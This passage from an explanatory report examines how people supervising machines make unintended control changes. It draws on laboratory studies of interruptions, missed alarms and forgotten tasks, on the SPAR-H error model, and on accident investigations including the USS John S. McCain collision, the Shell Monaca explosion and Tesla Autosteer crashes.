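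Neither experiment suggests that more effort would have prevented the students' errors. Li and colleagues report that in later studies with Byrne's game, praise and retraining were no better than practice alone at preventing omissions of the final step. A signal immediately before that step eliminated the omissions, but a steady signal that appeared earlier had no reliable effect.

### Failing to hear an alarm

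An alarm can help correct a wrong action only if someone notices it. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes two common explanations for unanswered alarms. Pilots may mistrust an alarm that is often false, or they may be so keen to silence the noise that they do not consider what it means. In both cases, the pilot has heard the alarm. Pilots may also miss an alarm because of inattentional deafness, the failure to notice a clearly audible sound when attention is elsewhere.

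In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator, one of them with windshear (a sudden change in the wind). An alarm sounded during each landing. All the pilots noticed it in the landing without windshear, but in the landing with windshear, 11 of the 28 did not report it or did not react properly.

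Eight of those 11 pilots flew the windshear landing first, before they had heard the alarm in the easier landing. Having heard an alarm recently therefore seems to help pilots notice it, which is a reason to include alarms in training. The result also suggests that people are most likely to miss the alarms they rarely hear.

A pilot who did not react properly may still have heard the alarm and given priority to the wind. Brain recordings can help to test this. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* reports recordings from 13 pilots in a moving simulator. The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which smoke filled the cockpit and the pilots had to make an emergency landing. In the difficult condition they missed 57.7 per cent of the alarms. The brain responded more weakly to missed alarms than to noticed ones, even about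 a tenth of a second after the sound. This is very early for a deliberate decision to ignore an alarm, so the pilots probably did not hear and dismiss all the alarms they missed.

The 57.7 per cent figure comes from alarms in a listening task added to the flight for the experiment. A pilot making an emergency landing has good reason to neglect such a task, so the figure is not a good estimate for real cockpit warnings.

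Supervisors can be busy directing machines or watching them. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* varied the two separately. Participants guided some aircraft, monitored others at the edge of the display, and listened for alarms. They missed 2 per cent of the alarms when they only had to listen, 28.76 per cent when they had few aircraft to guide, and 46.21 per cent when they had more. The number of aircraft they monitored made no significant difference.

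Other research on visual detail is inconsistent. *The unnoticed zoo* reports that 21 of Macdonald and Lavie's 28 observers noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, and only seven did so during a harder one. Murphy and colleagues then found no such effect in four experiments. The better guess is that the woman with six robots misses more sounds because of the robots she is actively directing than because of the pictures on her screen.

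Researchers also disagree about why the alarm goes unnoticed. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* cites studies in simulators and real aircraft to support the view that a demanding task uses up a limited central capacity. If so, people with a larger working memory should miss fewer alarms. But among the 13 pilots in the simulator, memory span did not predict who missed the alarms in the difficult condition. Only a test of how strongly vision dominated hearing did, and a sample of 13 is too small to settle the question.

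False alarms remain a problem even if inattentional deafness is real. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and reported that 83 per cent were false. The paper is about submarine technicians who would have to review an AI system's alerts and its written reasoning about them. These technicians are busiest when the submarine is in shallow or crowded water, which is also when a computer intrusion could do the most damage, so it is unsafe to assume that they can always review the same number of alerts. The paper is a proposal and contains no measurements. Its central claim, that such surroundings predict how well people review alerts, is still a hypothesis.

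### Forgetting a postponed task

Supervisors often decide to do something and then have to wait for the right moment. Psychologists call the ability to remember such an intention at the right moment prospective memory. Stone, Dismukes and Remington, in *Prospective memory in dynamic environments*, tested it with a task that resembled air traffic control. Twenty-eight students directed dots representing aeroplanes from one point to the next along a standard route. During each seven-minute trial they received three instructions to divert a particular plane at a particular point. Each instruction stayed on the screen for ten seconds and disappeared one, three or five minutes before the student could carry it out.

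When students had been told to send a plane along a non-standard route, they sent it along the standard route by mistake 7 to 8 per cent of the time with three planes on the screen, and 17 to 22 per cent of the time with seven or eight. These figures include only instructions that the students could still repeat correctly at the end of the trial, so the students remembered what to do but did not think of it when they needed to. Making them wait five minutes instead of one did not increase the errors.

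In a second experiment, 20 other students did the same task while repeating a recorded magazine article aloud. Error rates rose to 17–20 per cent with few planes and 28–34 per cent with many. Stone and colleagues think the talking prevented students from silently rehearsing the instructions. The talking did not make them worse overall at sending planes along the standard route. Someone who talks while supervising can therefore do the routine work well and have no warning that she is about to forget an exception.

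Air traffic controllers have lapses similar to those of students in a simple simulation. Stone and colleagues cite interviews in which half of the controllers recalled at least one memory lapse that brought two aircraft too close together. Before a 1991 collision at Los Angeles, a busy controller forgot an aircraft that she had told to wait on the runway.

*The Multitasking Myth*, by Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, compares airline procedures with what crews did on routine flights. The manuals describe a more or less fixed sequence of steps, but radio calls, late paperwork and requests from other staff keep interrupting it, so crews have to postpone steps or do them in a different order. For example, a crew may delay setting the flaps because there is slush on the taxiway. By the time they can set them, they have already passed the step that normally reminds them to do it. These observations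 can't show how much each interruption adds to the risk, but they do show that crews on ordinary flights, like people in the laboratory, lose cues and have to remember steps by themselves.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Engineers often estimate this limit with the fan-out formula:

Number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it before she can leave it alone again. Suppose each delivery robot can run for 60 seconds by itself and then needs 15 seconds of her time. While robot 1 is running by itself, she can deal with four others. With robot 1, that makes five:

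60 / 15 + 1 = 5

The supervisor has six robots, so she cannot quite keep up. One full round takes her 90 seconds, and each robot spends 15 of those seconds waiting for her.

Even five may be too many. A robot also has to wait while she notices that it needs help and works out what it was doing. If this takes 10 seconds, the formula gives a much lower limit:

60 / (15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4

In practice she can then supervise three machines. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* includes waiting times of this kind and also counts the time a drone spends in a queue behind other drones. The number of machines she can supervise therefore depends both on how well a machine runs without her and on how quickly the display shows her what it needs.

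The formula uses averages, so it doesn't account for two robots reaching a difficult crossing at the same moment, which may happen even if the supervisor has little to do for most of the hour. It also treats all delays as equal, although a ten-second delay is more dangerous when a robot is in front of an ambulance than when a parcel is waiting.

Above all, the formula leaves out errors. In the experiment by Stone and colleagues, each plane needed a decision about every 50 seconds, so a student could handle eight planes if each decision took no more than about six seconds. A decision only required clicking on the plane and then on its next destination, so by the formula's standard the students probably had time to spare. They still forgot around a fifth of the diversions when the screen was full. A supervisor can have enough time for every machine and still make more mistakes because she has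 more to remember.

### Too little to do

People do not always supervise machines better when they have fewer of them to supervise. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) had six volunteers spend 45 minutes steering a simulated drone around obstacles and another 45 minutes watching an automatic system do it. While watching, the volunteers had to acknowledge each change of course, so that they would press buttons about as often as when steering. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been.

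In the first half of the session, the median rate of mind wandering was 40 per cent in both conditions. In the second half, it stayed at 40 per cent when the volunteers steered but rose to 80 per cent when they watched. The automatic system had made no error up to then, and Gouraud and colleagues think the volunteers may have come to trust it and stopped paying attention. Pressing a button to acknowledge what the system had done evidently did not keep their minds on the task.

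The volunteers rated the workload as low in both conditions, and lower when they watched. But these ratings did not correlate with how much their minds wandered, so the passive role may have caused the mind wandering, rather than the low workload. The study also had only six participants and did not measure whether they missed more faults, though mind wandering is a plausible reason for missing one.

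Casner and Schooler, whom Gouraud and colleagues cite, similarly found that pilots' minds wandered more when everything seemed under control. The pilots used the time that automation had freed for unrelated thoughts instead of planning. Altmann and colleagues mention research by Ariga and Lleras which suggests that a short break can restore attention to a monotonous task, so a phone call that could cause a busy supervisor to skip a step could help a bored one.

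### Putting a number on the risk

Safety analysts use a method called SPAR-H to estimate how likely a nuclear plant operator is to make an error, including errors that nobody has counted. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts with a nominal error rate for the task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity and the quality of the interface. A factor above 1 raises the estimated error rate.

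Simple multiplication can lead to an impossible result. If the nominal rate is 0.01 and the factors multiply to 200, the probability of an error would be 2. SPAR-H has a formula that avoids this:

HEP = N·P / (N·(P − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the nominal rate and P is the product of the factors. The formula multiplies the odds of an error, rather than the probability, by P, so HEP stays below 1. In the example, HEP is 0.67.

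Suppose an operator has to press one control, with a nominal error rate of 0.001. She is under high stress (a factor of 2), the task is moderately complex (2) and the interface is poor (10). P is then 40:

HEP = 0.001 × 40 / (0.001 × 39 + 1) = 0.0385

That is about one error in 26 attempts. The poor interface alone gives about one in 100, and the stress and complexity with an ordinary interface give about one in 250. On these figures, improving the interface would prevent more errors than making the operator less busy.

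That conclusion depends on the factors, which rest on weak data. They come largely from older methods and expert judgement, not from experiments that changed one condition at a time and counted the errors. SPAR-H also has no separate factor for interruptions, so the analyst must decide whether a ringing telephone counts as stress, complexity or neither. Multiplying the factors implies that a poor interface raises the chance of error by the same proportion whether the operator is calm or busy. The interruption experiments give some reason to doubt this, since a display that shows where a person stopped should help most when she has just been interrupted.

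Nominal error rates may also not apply to new equipment. In a modern nuclear control room, an operator may have to find the right screen and select the right pump before she can start it. She can make a mistake at each step, so an error rate for a switch on a wall panel may not apply. Jang and colleagues therefore ran experiments to estimate error probabilities for screen-based nuclear controls. Such measurements can provide a better starting rate, but an analyst still needs to know how much a busy shift would increase it.

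The laboratory experiments give some idea of that increase. The table shows the error rate with the added demand divided by the rate without it. For Stone's experiment, both rates are averages over the three delays.

| Error | Added demand | Rate without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step (Altmann and colleagues) | 4.4-second interruption | 1.8% | 3.2 times |
| Wrong step (Altmann and colleagues) | 2.8-second interruption | 2.0% | 2.2 times |
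| Last step omitted (Li and colleagues) | 75-second interruption | 8.6% | 3.5 times |
| Wrong compartment (Li and colleagues) | 75-second interruption | 0.6% | 38 times |
| Compartment not activated (Li and colleagues) | 75-second interruption | 4.0% | 0.8 times |
| Diversion forgotten (Stone and colleagues) | Seven or eight planes instead of three | 8% | 2.6 times |
| Alarm missed (*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*) | More aircraft to guide | 29% | 1.6 times |

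Even the lowest starting rate is six times the 0.001 in the worked example. This difference does not show that SPAR-H underestimates error rates, because experimenters choose tasks that produce enough errors to analyse, and their participants have usually had little practice and nothing serious to lose.

The relative increases in error may apply to real work better than the error rates themselves. Most are between about 1.5-fold and 3.5-fold, so a factor of 2 for a stressful situation is not unreasonable. But the same 75-second interruption made one error 38 times as frequent and had no detectable effect on another. An analyst who applies a single factor to all of a busy operator's errors will badly underestimate how often some occur and overestimate others. For mode errors, Li's result gives little support for any increase, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

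## What do accident investigations show?

Accident investigators study people at work rather than in a laboratory, and can often tell from recorders and interviews which control moved and when. In the six accidents described here, which involved a chemical plant, two ships, two airliners and a drone, people changed a control setting by mistake or left a control in a setting they did not intend.

### Shell Polymers Monaca, 2025

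On 4 June 2025 a furnace exploded at Shell's petrochemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene. Workers had taken Furnace 5 out of service to clean its coke trap, a vertical pipe that collects solid carbon, and were returning it to service. Two motor-operated valves in a row separated the furnace from a quench tower, which other furnaces were feeding with flammable gas. If both valves opened, gas could flow back from the tower into Furnace 5, where the pilot flames were already burning.

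At a Shell chemical plant, a process control engineer was assigned to open a valve, a job the engineer had never done before. The engineer meant to open the valve on the tower side but sent the command to the one on the furnace side, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a blog post about the official investigation. The tower-side valve later opened as well. Six minutes after the wrong command, gas ignited and the explosion broke through a furnace wall, according to gHale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026). Nobody was seriously injured. Shell estimated the damage at $95 million, according to *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026), a summary by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

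Three valves appeared on the same screen, with tags that differed only in the last digit, and the system did not ask for confirmation. Bureaucracy Times also reports that the engineer had to put the safety system into a debug mode to operate either the furnace-side or the tower-side valve, and that the screen then refreshed and jumped back to the top. This may explain the slip, because the furnace-side valve was near the top of the screen and the tower-side valve near the bottom. Someone who had already scrolled down to the right valve would now be looking at the wrong one, with almost the same name.

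An alarm went off when the furnace-side valve began to move. The alarm's description differed by little more than a digit from that of the alarm the operators expected. They knew a valve was due to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing else.

Shell had relied on 11 safeguards against such an explosion, all of them administrative, so they worked only if people knew and followed the rules. If each had failed independently half the time, all 11 would have failed in only about one in 2,000 operations. Shell had done essentially the same operation 19 times before the accident, so the safeguards probably did not fail independently. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell's hazard analysis listed a high-methane alarm and a start-up procedure as safeguards. On the day of the accident, the alarm was inactive and nobody was using that procedure.

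The furnace's licensor, Linde, had designed protections, including a key system to stop people from opening the valves in the wrong order. Shell had not set these up for a furnace isolated by two closed valves. Its hazard team had judged that further engineered controls would cost far too much for the risk they removed.

After the explosion, Shell let operations staff move the valves from a local panel, so an engineer no longer has to override the safety system. New logic keeps the tower-side valve shut if the furnace-side valve is open by mistake, and staff have a new step-by-step procedure. The CSB recommended that Shell look for other hazards at the plant that only administrative controls address, and install an engineered control against backflow that works in every mode of furnace operation.

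### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was both steering and controlling the engines, and had to hold a few degrees of right rudder against the current. At 5:19 a.m. the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble doing both, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, and ordered the crew to give control of the throttles to a second sailor, the lee helmsman, at the next console.

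The crew used touchscreens to move controls from one console to another. They meant to transfer only the throttles but transferred the steering too. They also "un-ganged" the throttles, so the port and starboard engines no longer changed speed together. The helmsman found that the ship did not respond and reported a loss of steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that steering was available throughout. Steering control was at the lee helmsman's console, where nobody was holding right rudder.

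The ship began to turn left, towards the tanker. When the lee helmsman responded to an order to slow down, the two throttles became mismatched, which unbalanced the thrust. Sailors in a compartment at the stern, who can also steer the ship, briefly turned the rudder left and made the turn worse. The ships collided at 5:24, at most five minutes after the transfer. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

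The crew were steering in backup manual mode, in which one console can take control of the steering without any action at the console that loses it. The mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfer, and the NTSB listed its use as a contributing cause. Investigators also criticised the touchscreen throttles because the lee helmsman could not feel whether the two throttles were moving together.

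Pressing an emergency override button at the console would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, according to a finding reprinted in PassageMaker, a boating magazine. The crew also had a procedure for loss of steering but did not follow it.

The NTSB recommended that, except in an emergency, destroyers with this bridge system use the computer-assisted steering modes, which keep the safeguard. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would return physical throttles to destroyers that had touchscreen ones.

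### The Predator drone near Nogales, 2006

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, during a night patrol for US Customs and Border Protection. Nobody was hurt. The pilot flew the drone from one of two similar consoles on the ground, and a colleague normally used the other to control the camera. When the pilot's console froze, he decided to fly from the camera console.

Each console had a lever whose function depended on what the console was controlling. The lever adjusted the iris, the opening that lets in light, when the console controlled the camera, and it controlled the engine when the console controlled the aircraft. In the engine role, one end of the lever's travel cut off the fuel. The checklist told the pilot to match the levers on both consoles before he switched control between them. He told the NTSB that he was in a hurry and did not match them. The lever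 on the camera console was in the fuel cut-off position, so the engine stopped as soon as that console took control of the aircraft.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He then shut down the ground transmitter on purpose, expecting the drone's lost-contact procedure to save it by making it climb and follow a preset route. Without an engine, it could not climb. It sank until hills or the curve of the ground blocked the radio signal, and the crew could not regain contact. The pilot was working on a different problem during the several minutes in which he could have corrected the lever with a simple movement.

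The NTSB named his failure to use the checklist as a cause, along with the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. It also cited repeated console freezes that nobody had fixed. In 2007 it issued 22 recommendations, including one for changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and another for clearer warnings of urgent faults, such as a stopped engine, presented in order of importance.

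### Atlas Air flight 3591, 2019

On 23 February 2019, a Boeing 767 cargo aircraft was flying around bad weather as it descended towards Houston. The first officer was flying with the autopilot on while the captain talked to air traffic control and prepared for the approach. The first officer had also had trouble with a flight display shortly before.

At about 6,000 feet the aircraft entered go-around mode, which is used to break off a landing. The switch for this mode is on the thrust levers, close to the speed brake lever. The NTSB concluded that the first officer had probably touched the switch with his wrist or watch while holding the speed brake lever. The engines increased power and the nose rose slightly. The displays showed the new mode, but neither pilot mentioned it.

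A few seconds later, the first officer pushed the nose down hard. He said the aircraft was stalling, although there was no stall warning and the recorded speed was well above stall speed. In cloud, strong forward acceleration can feel like a steep climb, and investigators think this illusion misled him. The aircraft struck shallow water about half a minute after the mode change, killing both pilots and a third who was travelling as a passenger.

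The aircraft would have kept flying safely in go-around mode if neither pilot had touched the controls. The NTSB therefore listed the first officer's response first in its statement of cause, then the captain's failure to monitor the flight path and take over. It asked the FAA to warn crews of Boeing 757s and 767s that a hand on the speed brake lever can touch the go-around switch. It also criticised the airline industry's methods for selecting pilots, because the first officer had a record of training difficulties. The FAA issued its rule for a national database of pilot records in 2021, much later than the NTSB thought it should have.

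### Yeti Airlines flight 691, 2023

On 15 January 2023 an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed on approach to Pokhara in Nepal and killed all 72 people on board. The airport had opened two weeks earlier. The captain was flying the aircraft while an instructor captain beside her watched and operated other controls. They were making a tight visual turn onto the runway, with high ground nearby.

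The captain asked for flaps 30, a setting that increases lift for landing. The instructor confirmed it, but the flaps did not move. Instead, both propellers went into feather: their blades turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. Nepal's investigation commission concluded that the most probable cause was that the instructor had moved the two condition levers, which control the propellers and are next to the flap lever.

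A caution chime sounded within seconds, and the engine displays showed the loss of torque. The crew went through the landing checklist without mentioning either. The flaps moved to 30 degrees about 20 seconds after the first request, but the condition levers stayed where they were. The captain later said the engines were giving no power. The pilots pushed the power levers forward, but this could not help while the propellers were in feather. They had about a minute between the wrong movement and the crash.

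The commission named high workload as a contributing factor and linked it to the new airport, the terrain and the tight circuit. It also listed gaps in training for the approach, poor adherence to procedures and conversation unrelated to the flight. Nobody had properly assessed the visual circuit for that runway before airlines began to use it. The remedies for these problems are mostly changes to training and to the approach itself, but a crew at a familiar airport can also reach for the wrong lever.

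### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

The New Zealand Navy's survey ship Manawanui ran aground on 5 October 2024 while mapping a reef off the south coast of Samoa. All 75 people on board escaped, but the ship caught fire and sank.

The crew had mistakenly left the autopilot on, so when they tried to turn the ship away from the reef, it kept to its heading. They thought the thrusters that steer and drive the ship had failed. A panel showed whether the autopilot was on, and the Navy's procedure for a suspected thruster failure should have led them to check that panel. The ship covered the last few hundred metres to the reef in a few minutes.

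A naval court of inquiry reported in April 2025 that the autopilot had been the problem and the thrusters had been working. It also found weaknesses in the crew's training and in planning for the survey.

### How the unintended changes happened

The table classifies the accidents by the five routes from the robot example. Two accidents need more than one route.

| Accident | Route | What people believed | Time to recover |
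|---|---|---|---|
| Monaca | Wrong control | The expected valve was opening | Six minutes |
| McCain | Wrong control for the steering; wrong mode for the throttles | The steering had failed | Five minutes at most |
| Nogales | An input to one function switched off another | The lost-contact procedure would save the drone | Several minutes |
| Atlas Air 3591 | Wrong control | The aircraft was stalling | Half a minute |
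| Yeti 691 | Wrong control | The flaps were moving to 30 degrees | One minute |
| Manawanui | Autopilot left on, then wrong mode | The thrusters had failed | A few minutes |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Atlas first officer probably did not know that he had touched a control, so he did not choose a wrong one. The Nogales accident partly resembles a mode error because the lever had two functions, but the pilot did not move the lever with the wrong function in mind. The fuel was cut off when he changed consoles. On the Manawanui, leaving the autopilot on was an omission, like forgetting to restore an alarm, and it turned the later steering commands into mode errors.

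The fifth route, a wrong answer or approval, does not appear at all, but little can be inferred from this about how often it happens. A recorder can show that a lever moved when nobody had asked for it to move, whereas an approval based on a wrong belief looks the same in the record as a sound one.

In every case there was time to undo the change if somebody had known what it was, since moving a lever or closing a valve takes seconds. But the crews of both ships looked for a broken machine, and most Dutch airline pilots likewise blamed a malfunction for their latest automation surprise. The belief that something was broken also led people to do things that could not help. The Nogales pilot cut his own link to the aircraft, and the Pokhara crew pushed levers that had no effect.

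At Monaca and Pokhara, people later completed the action they had first intended but did not undo the wrong one. The correct valve opened at Monaca, and the flaps reached 30 degrees at Pokhara. This may have made both errors harder to find, because a missing result can alert people that something has gone wrong. Once they see the result they expected, they have less reason to look for a mistake.

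The alarms were of little use for a similar reason. To correct the change quickly, each crew needed to know which control was in the wrong position. At Monaca, the alarm fitted what the operators expected, so it seemed to confirm that all was well. At Pokhara, the chime drew attention to a problem without identifying the lever.

Both the Monaca engineer and the McCain's crew were also working in a mode that removed a protection. The engineer had to override the safety system to do an ordinary job, and the crew chose backup manual mode for ordinary steering. As a result, these protections could do little to prevent mistakes during the riskiest part of the work.

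### Was the workload high?

The evidence is clearest for Yeti 691, because the commission named high workload as a contributing factor. On the McCain, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to do two jobs and decided to divide the work, and the crew made the error while dividing it. Reducing one person's workload may therefore require a risky control change. The NTSB concluded that changing the configuration of critical controls close to other vessels increased the risk of an accident. The captain had also not posted the larger specialist team that the Navy uses in difficult waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017). Professional Mariner adds that investigators were concerned about fatigue, which can impair a person even when workload is low.

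The evidence from the other two aircraft is weaker. The Nogales pilot was under time pressure, since his console had frozen and he said he was hurrying, but he had few other tasks that we know of. The Atlas captain was busy with the radio and the approach, which is a normal division of work between two pilots. This better explains why he was slow to notice the dive than why the first officer touched the switch.

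The published findings on Monaca do not show that the engineer was overloaded. They focus on the engineer's limited process knowledge, the fact that the engineer had never done the job, and a screen that made the valves hard to tell apart. Giving the engineer fewer tasks would not have made the valve tags any clearer. CSB chairman Steve Owens, quoted in Chemical Processing, drew the lessons that people need experience of the critical tasks they perform and that control systems must be easy to understand. The main findings on the Manawanui likewise concern training, planning and a failure to check the autopilot.

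High workload is therefore well documented in two of the six accidents. This neither confirms nor refutes the experiments on workload. To compare accident rates, investigators would need to know how much ordinary work takes place under high workload:

Ratio of accident rates = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here *a* is the share of accidents that happen under high workload, and *b* is the share of working time that is busy. If *a* is one third and people are also busy for a third of their working time, the ratio is 1 and high workload makes no difference. If they are busy for only a tenth of it, the ratio is 4.5. Nobody measured *b* for any of these jobs, and six accidents are far too few to estimate *a*.

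### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators rarely learn about slips that caused no harm. Suppose a Shell engineer had opened the wrong valve the year before, noticed the tag and closed it again. The event might have left only a line in a computer log. Without a count of such events, nobody can work out how often a wrong click leads to an explosion, or how many wrong clicks people correct by themselves.

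Shell's 19 earlier operations are the closest thing to such a count in these cases, but 19 successes are too few to show that the risk was low enough. If the chance of an explosion had been as high as one in seven each time, Shell would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 19 safely. The true risk was probably much lower.

Severe accidents are also an unrepresentative sample of errors. Investigators put most effort into events with many deaths or great damage, and these tend to involve controls that can do great harm quickly. A forgotten setting that slightly degrades a machine for months would never be among them. The table adds a further bias, because its six cases were chosen for involving an unintended control change. Including the SpaceShipTwo spaceplane accident of 2014 or the crash of Emirates flight 521 in 2016 would have changed the table's balance. The four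 entries for "wrong control" are therefore not evidence that two-thirds of serious accidents begin that way.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. The McCain's helmsman knew only that the rudder did not respond, while anyone who knows how the voyage ended can see that the crew should have pressed the override button. Fair criticism is based on what people knew, or had good reason to find out, before the accident. By that standard, the crew are still open to some criticism, because the Navy already had a procedure for loss of steering. Shell is more clearly open to criticism, because its own analysts had identified backflow as a potentially fatal hazard, and people could have checked before the job whether the methane alarm was active.

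Hindsight also affects judgements of cost. A $95 million explosion does not prove that an engineered control was worth buying, since protecting against every unlikely loss would waste a great deal of money. Shell's decision looks poor because it counted on safeguards that were not operating. The calculated risk should be higher with the alarm inactive, whether or not a furnace has exploded.

Even a careful investigation leaves room to disagree about the cause. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the US Navy's report and the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) all cover the same five minutes. According to The Maritime Executive's summary, the Navy's report attributed the collision to a simple human error, confusion over who had the helm. A Riviera headline blamed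 touchscreens. The NTSB blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. These accounts can all be true, because each stops at a different point in the chain of events, but each suggests a different remedy.

The least certain part of the record is what the operator believed. The Nogales pilot told investigators he had hurried past the checklist. The pilots of Atlas 3591 and Yeti 691 died, so investigators had to infer their beliefs from their voices and the movement of the controls. Such inferences are usually good enough when a pilot confirms "flaps 30" but the propellers feather, and much less reliable when a control moves and nobody says why.

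### Air India flight 171

Air India 171 shows the risk of counting an accident as a mistaken control change too early. On 12 June 2025, a Boeing 787 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, and 260 people died. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. According to AVweb's (2026) summary, the aircraft had reached 180 knots when its two fuel control switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", about one second apart. Somebody moved the switches back, and one engine began to recover, but too late to prevent the crash.

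The voice recorder captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denying that he had. Investigators did not identify which pilot said what or establish why the switches moved, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026).

This accident could have involved the same kind of mistake as Yeti 691, in which a pilot probably reached for one control and moved another. It does not belong here if one pilot moved the switches on purpose or if a technical fault was responsible. The denial does not settle the matter, because a pilot who had made a slip without noticing, one who had done nothing and one who was lying would all give the same answer.

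The physical evidence is also inconclusive. In 2018 the FAA warned that the locking feature on such switches could disengage. Air India had not done the suggested inspections, which were voluntary, but it later inspected its Boeing 787 and 737 fleets and reported no problems.

In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found nothing wrong with the fuel control switch, including its lock. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presents this as a result for the crashed aircraft, but also links the tests to airworthiness checks after a grounding in February 2026. It is therefore not certain that the tested switch came from the crashed aircraft. An examination of the whole thrust control module was still under way. A sound switch would make one kind of fault less likely, but would not show who moved it or why.

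On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost complete. On 30 November a pilots' federation asked investigators to examine a January 2022 electrical fire on the same aircraft, as Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports. The federation did not claim that the fire had caused the crash. The final report had still not been released and had no release date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

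A better guard could stop an accidental movement, but it would do nothing about an electrical fault and little about a pilot determined to move the control. Until investigators establish which of these was involved, the crash is not evidence for or against any measure for preventing unintended control changes.

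## How do drivers and remote supervisors of AI systems change controls by mistake?

Individual accident reports cannot show how many similar cases there are, but crashes of partly self-driving cars have been counted. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 Tesla crashes in which Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), in 111 of the remaining 467 crashes the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

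### How a driver switches off Autosteer by steering

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. If the driver turns the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switches off but the cruise control stays on. A driver who does not realise this may let the car carry on at the same speed with nobody steering it.

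How quickly the car then leaves its lane depends on its speed and on the angle between its heading and the lane:

Time to leave the lane = spare width / (speed × sin(angle))

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) on a straight road, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it points one degree away from the lane, it drifts sideways at about half a metre a second:

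0.9 / (30 × sin 1°) = 1.7 seconds

At half a degree, it takes 3.4 seconds. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on 55 of the 111 cases. In 43 of those 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. The pilots of Yeti 691 had about a minute to discover their error, and the crew of the John S. McCain had up to five minutes. The driver's correction is even simpler than theirs, since she only has to steer, but she has far less time to realize she needs to.

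NHTSA writes that drivers may have deactivated Autosteer "inadvertently or unknowingly", which are different errors. A driver who pulls on the wheel while reaching for a bag on the back seat has made a slip. A driver who deliberately steers away from a lorry, believing that Autosteer will take over again afterwards, has made a mistake. Her steering also switched off Autosteer, just as the "manual" button also turned off the delivery robot's obstacle stop. The crash count does not separate slips from mistakes. A higher steering threshold would prevent some of the slips, but it would not help drivers who mean to steer, and it would make the car harder to take over in an emergency.

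Drivers can switch off Tesla's Autosteer by mistake because turning the steering wheel cancels it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times and steer when necessary, so they hold this control for the whole journey. NHTSA's testers also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering. A driver who wanted to adjust the car's position had to steer against it, and doing so switched Autosteer off. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

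After a brief nudge, a car with such a system does not stay in a state where it controls its speed but not its direction. Automatic resumption may confuse drivers in other ways, for instance if they cannot tell when the car has started steering again. A driver who wrongly expects Autosteer to resume is expecting it to do what other cars do.

### What the 111 crashes can and cannot show

NHTSA sorted the 467 relevant crashes into three types. It analysed the earlier crashes in detail, using vehicle data and video. For the later crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and data logs for only some.

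| What happened | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on the road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| The driver overrode Autosteer by mistake | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |

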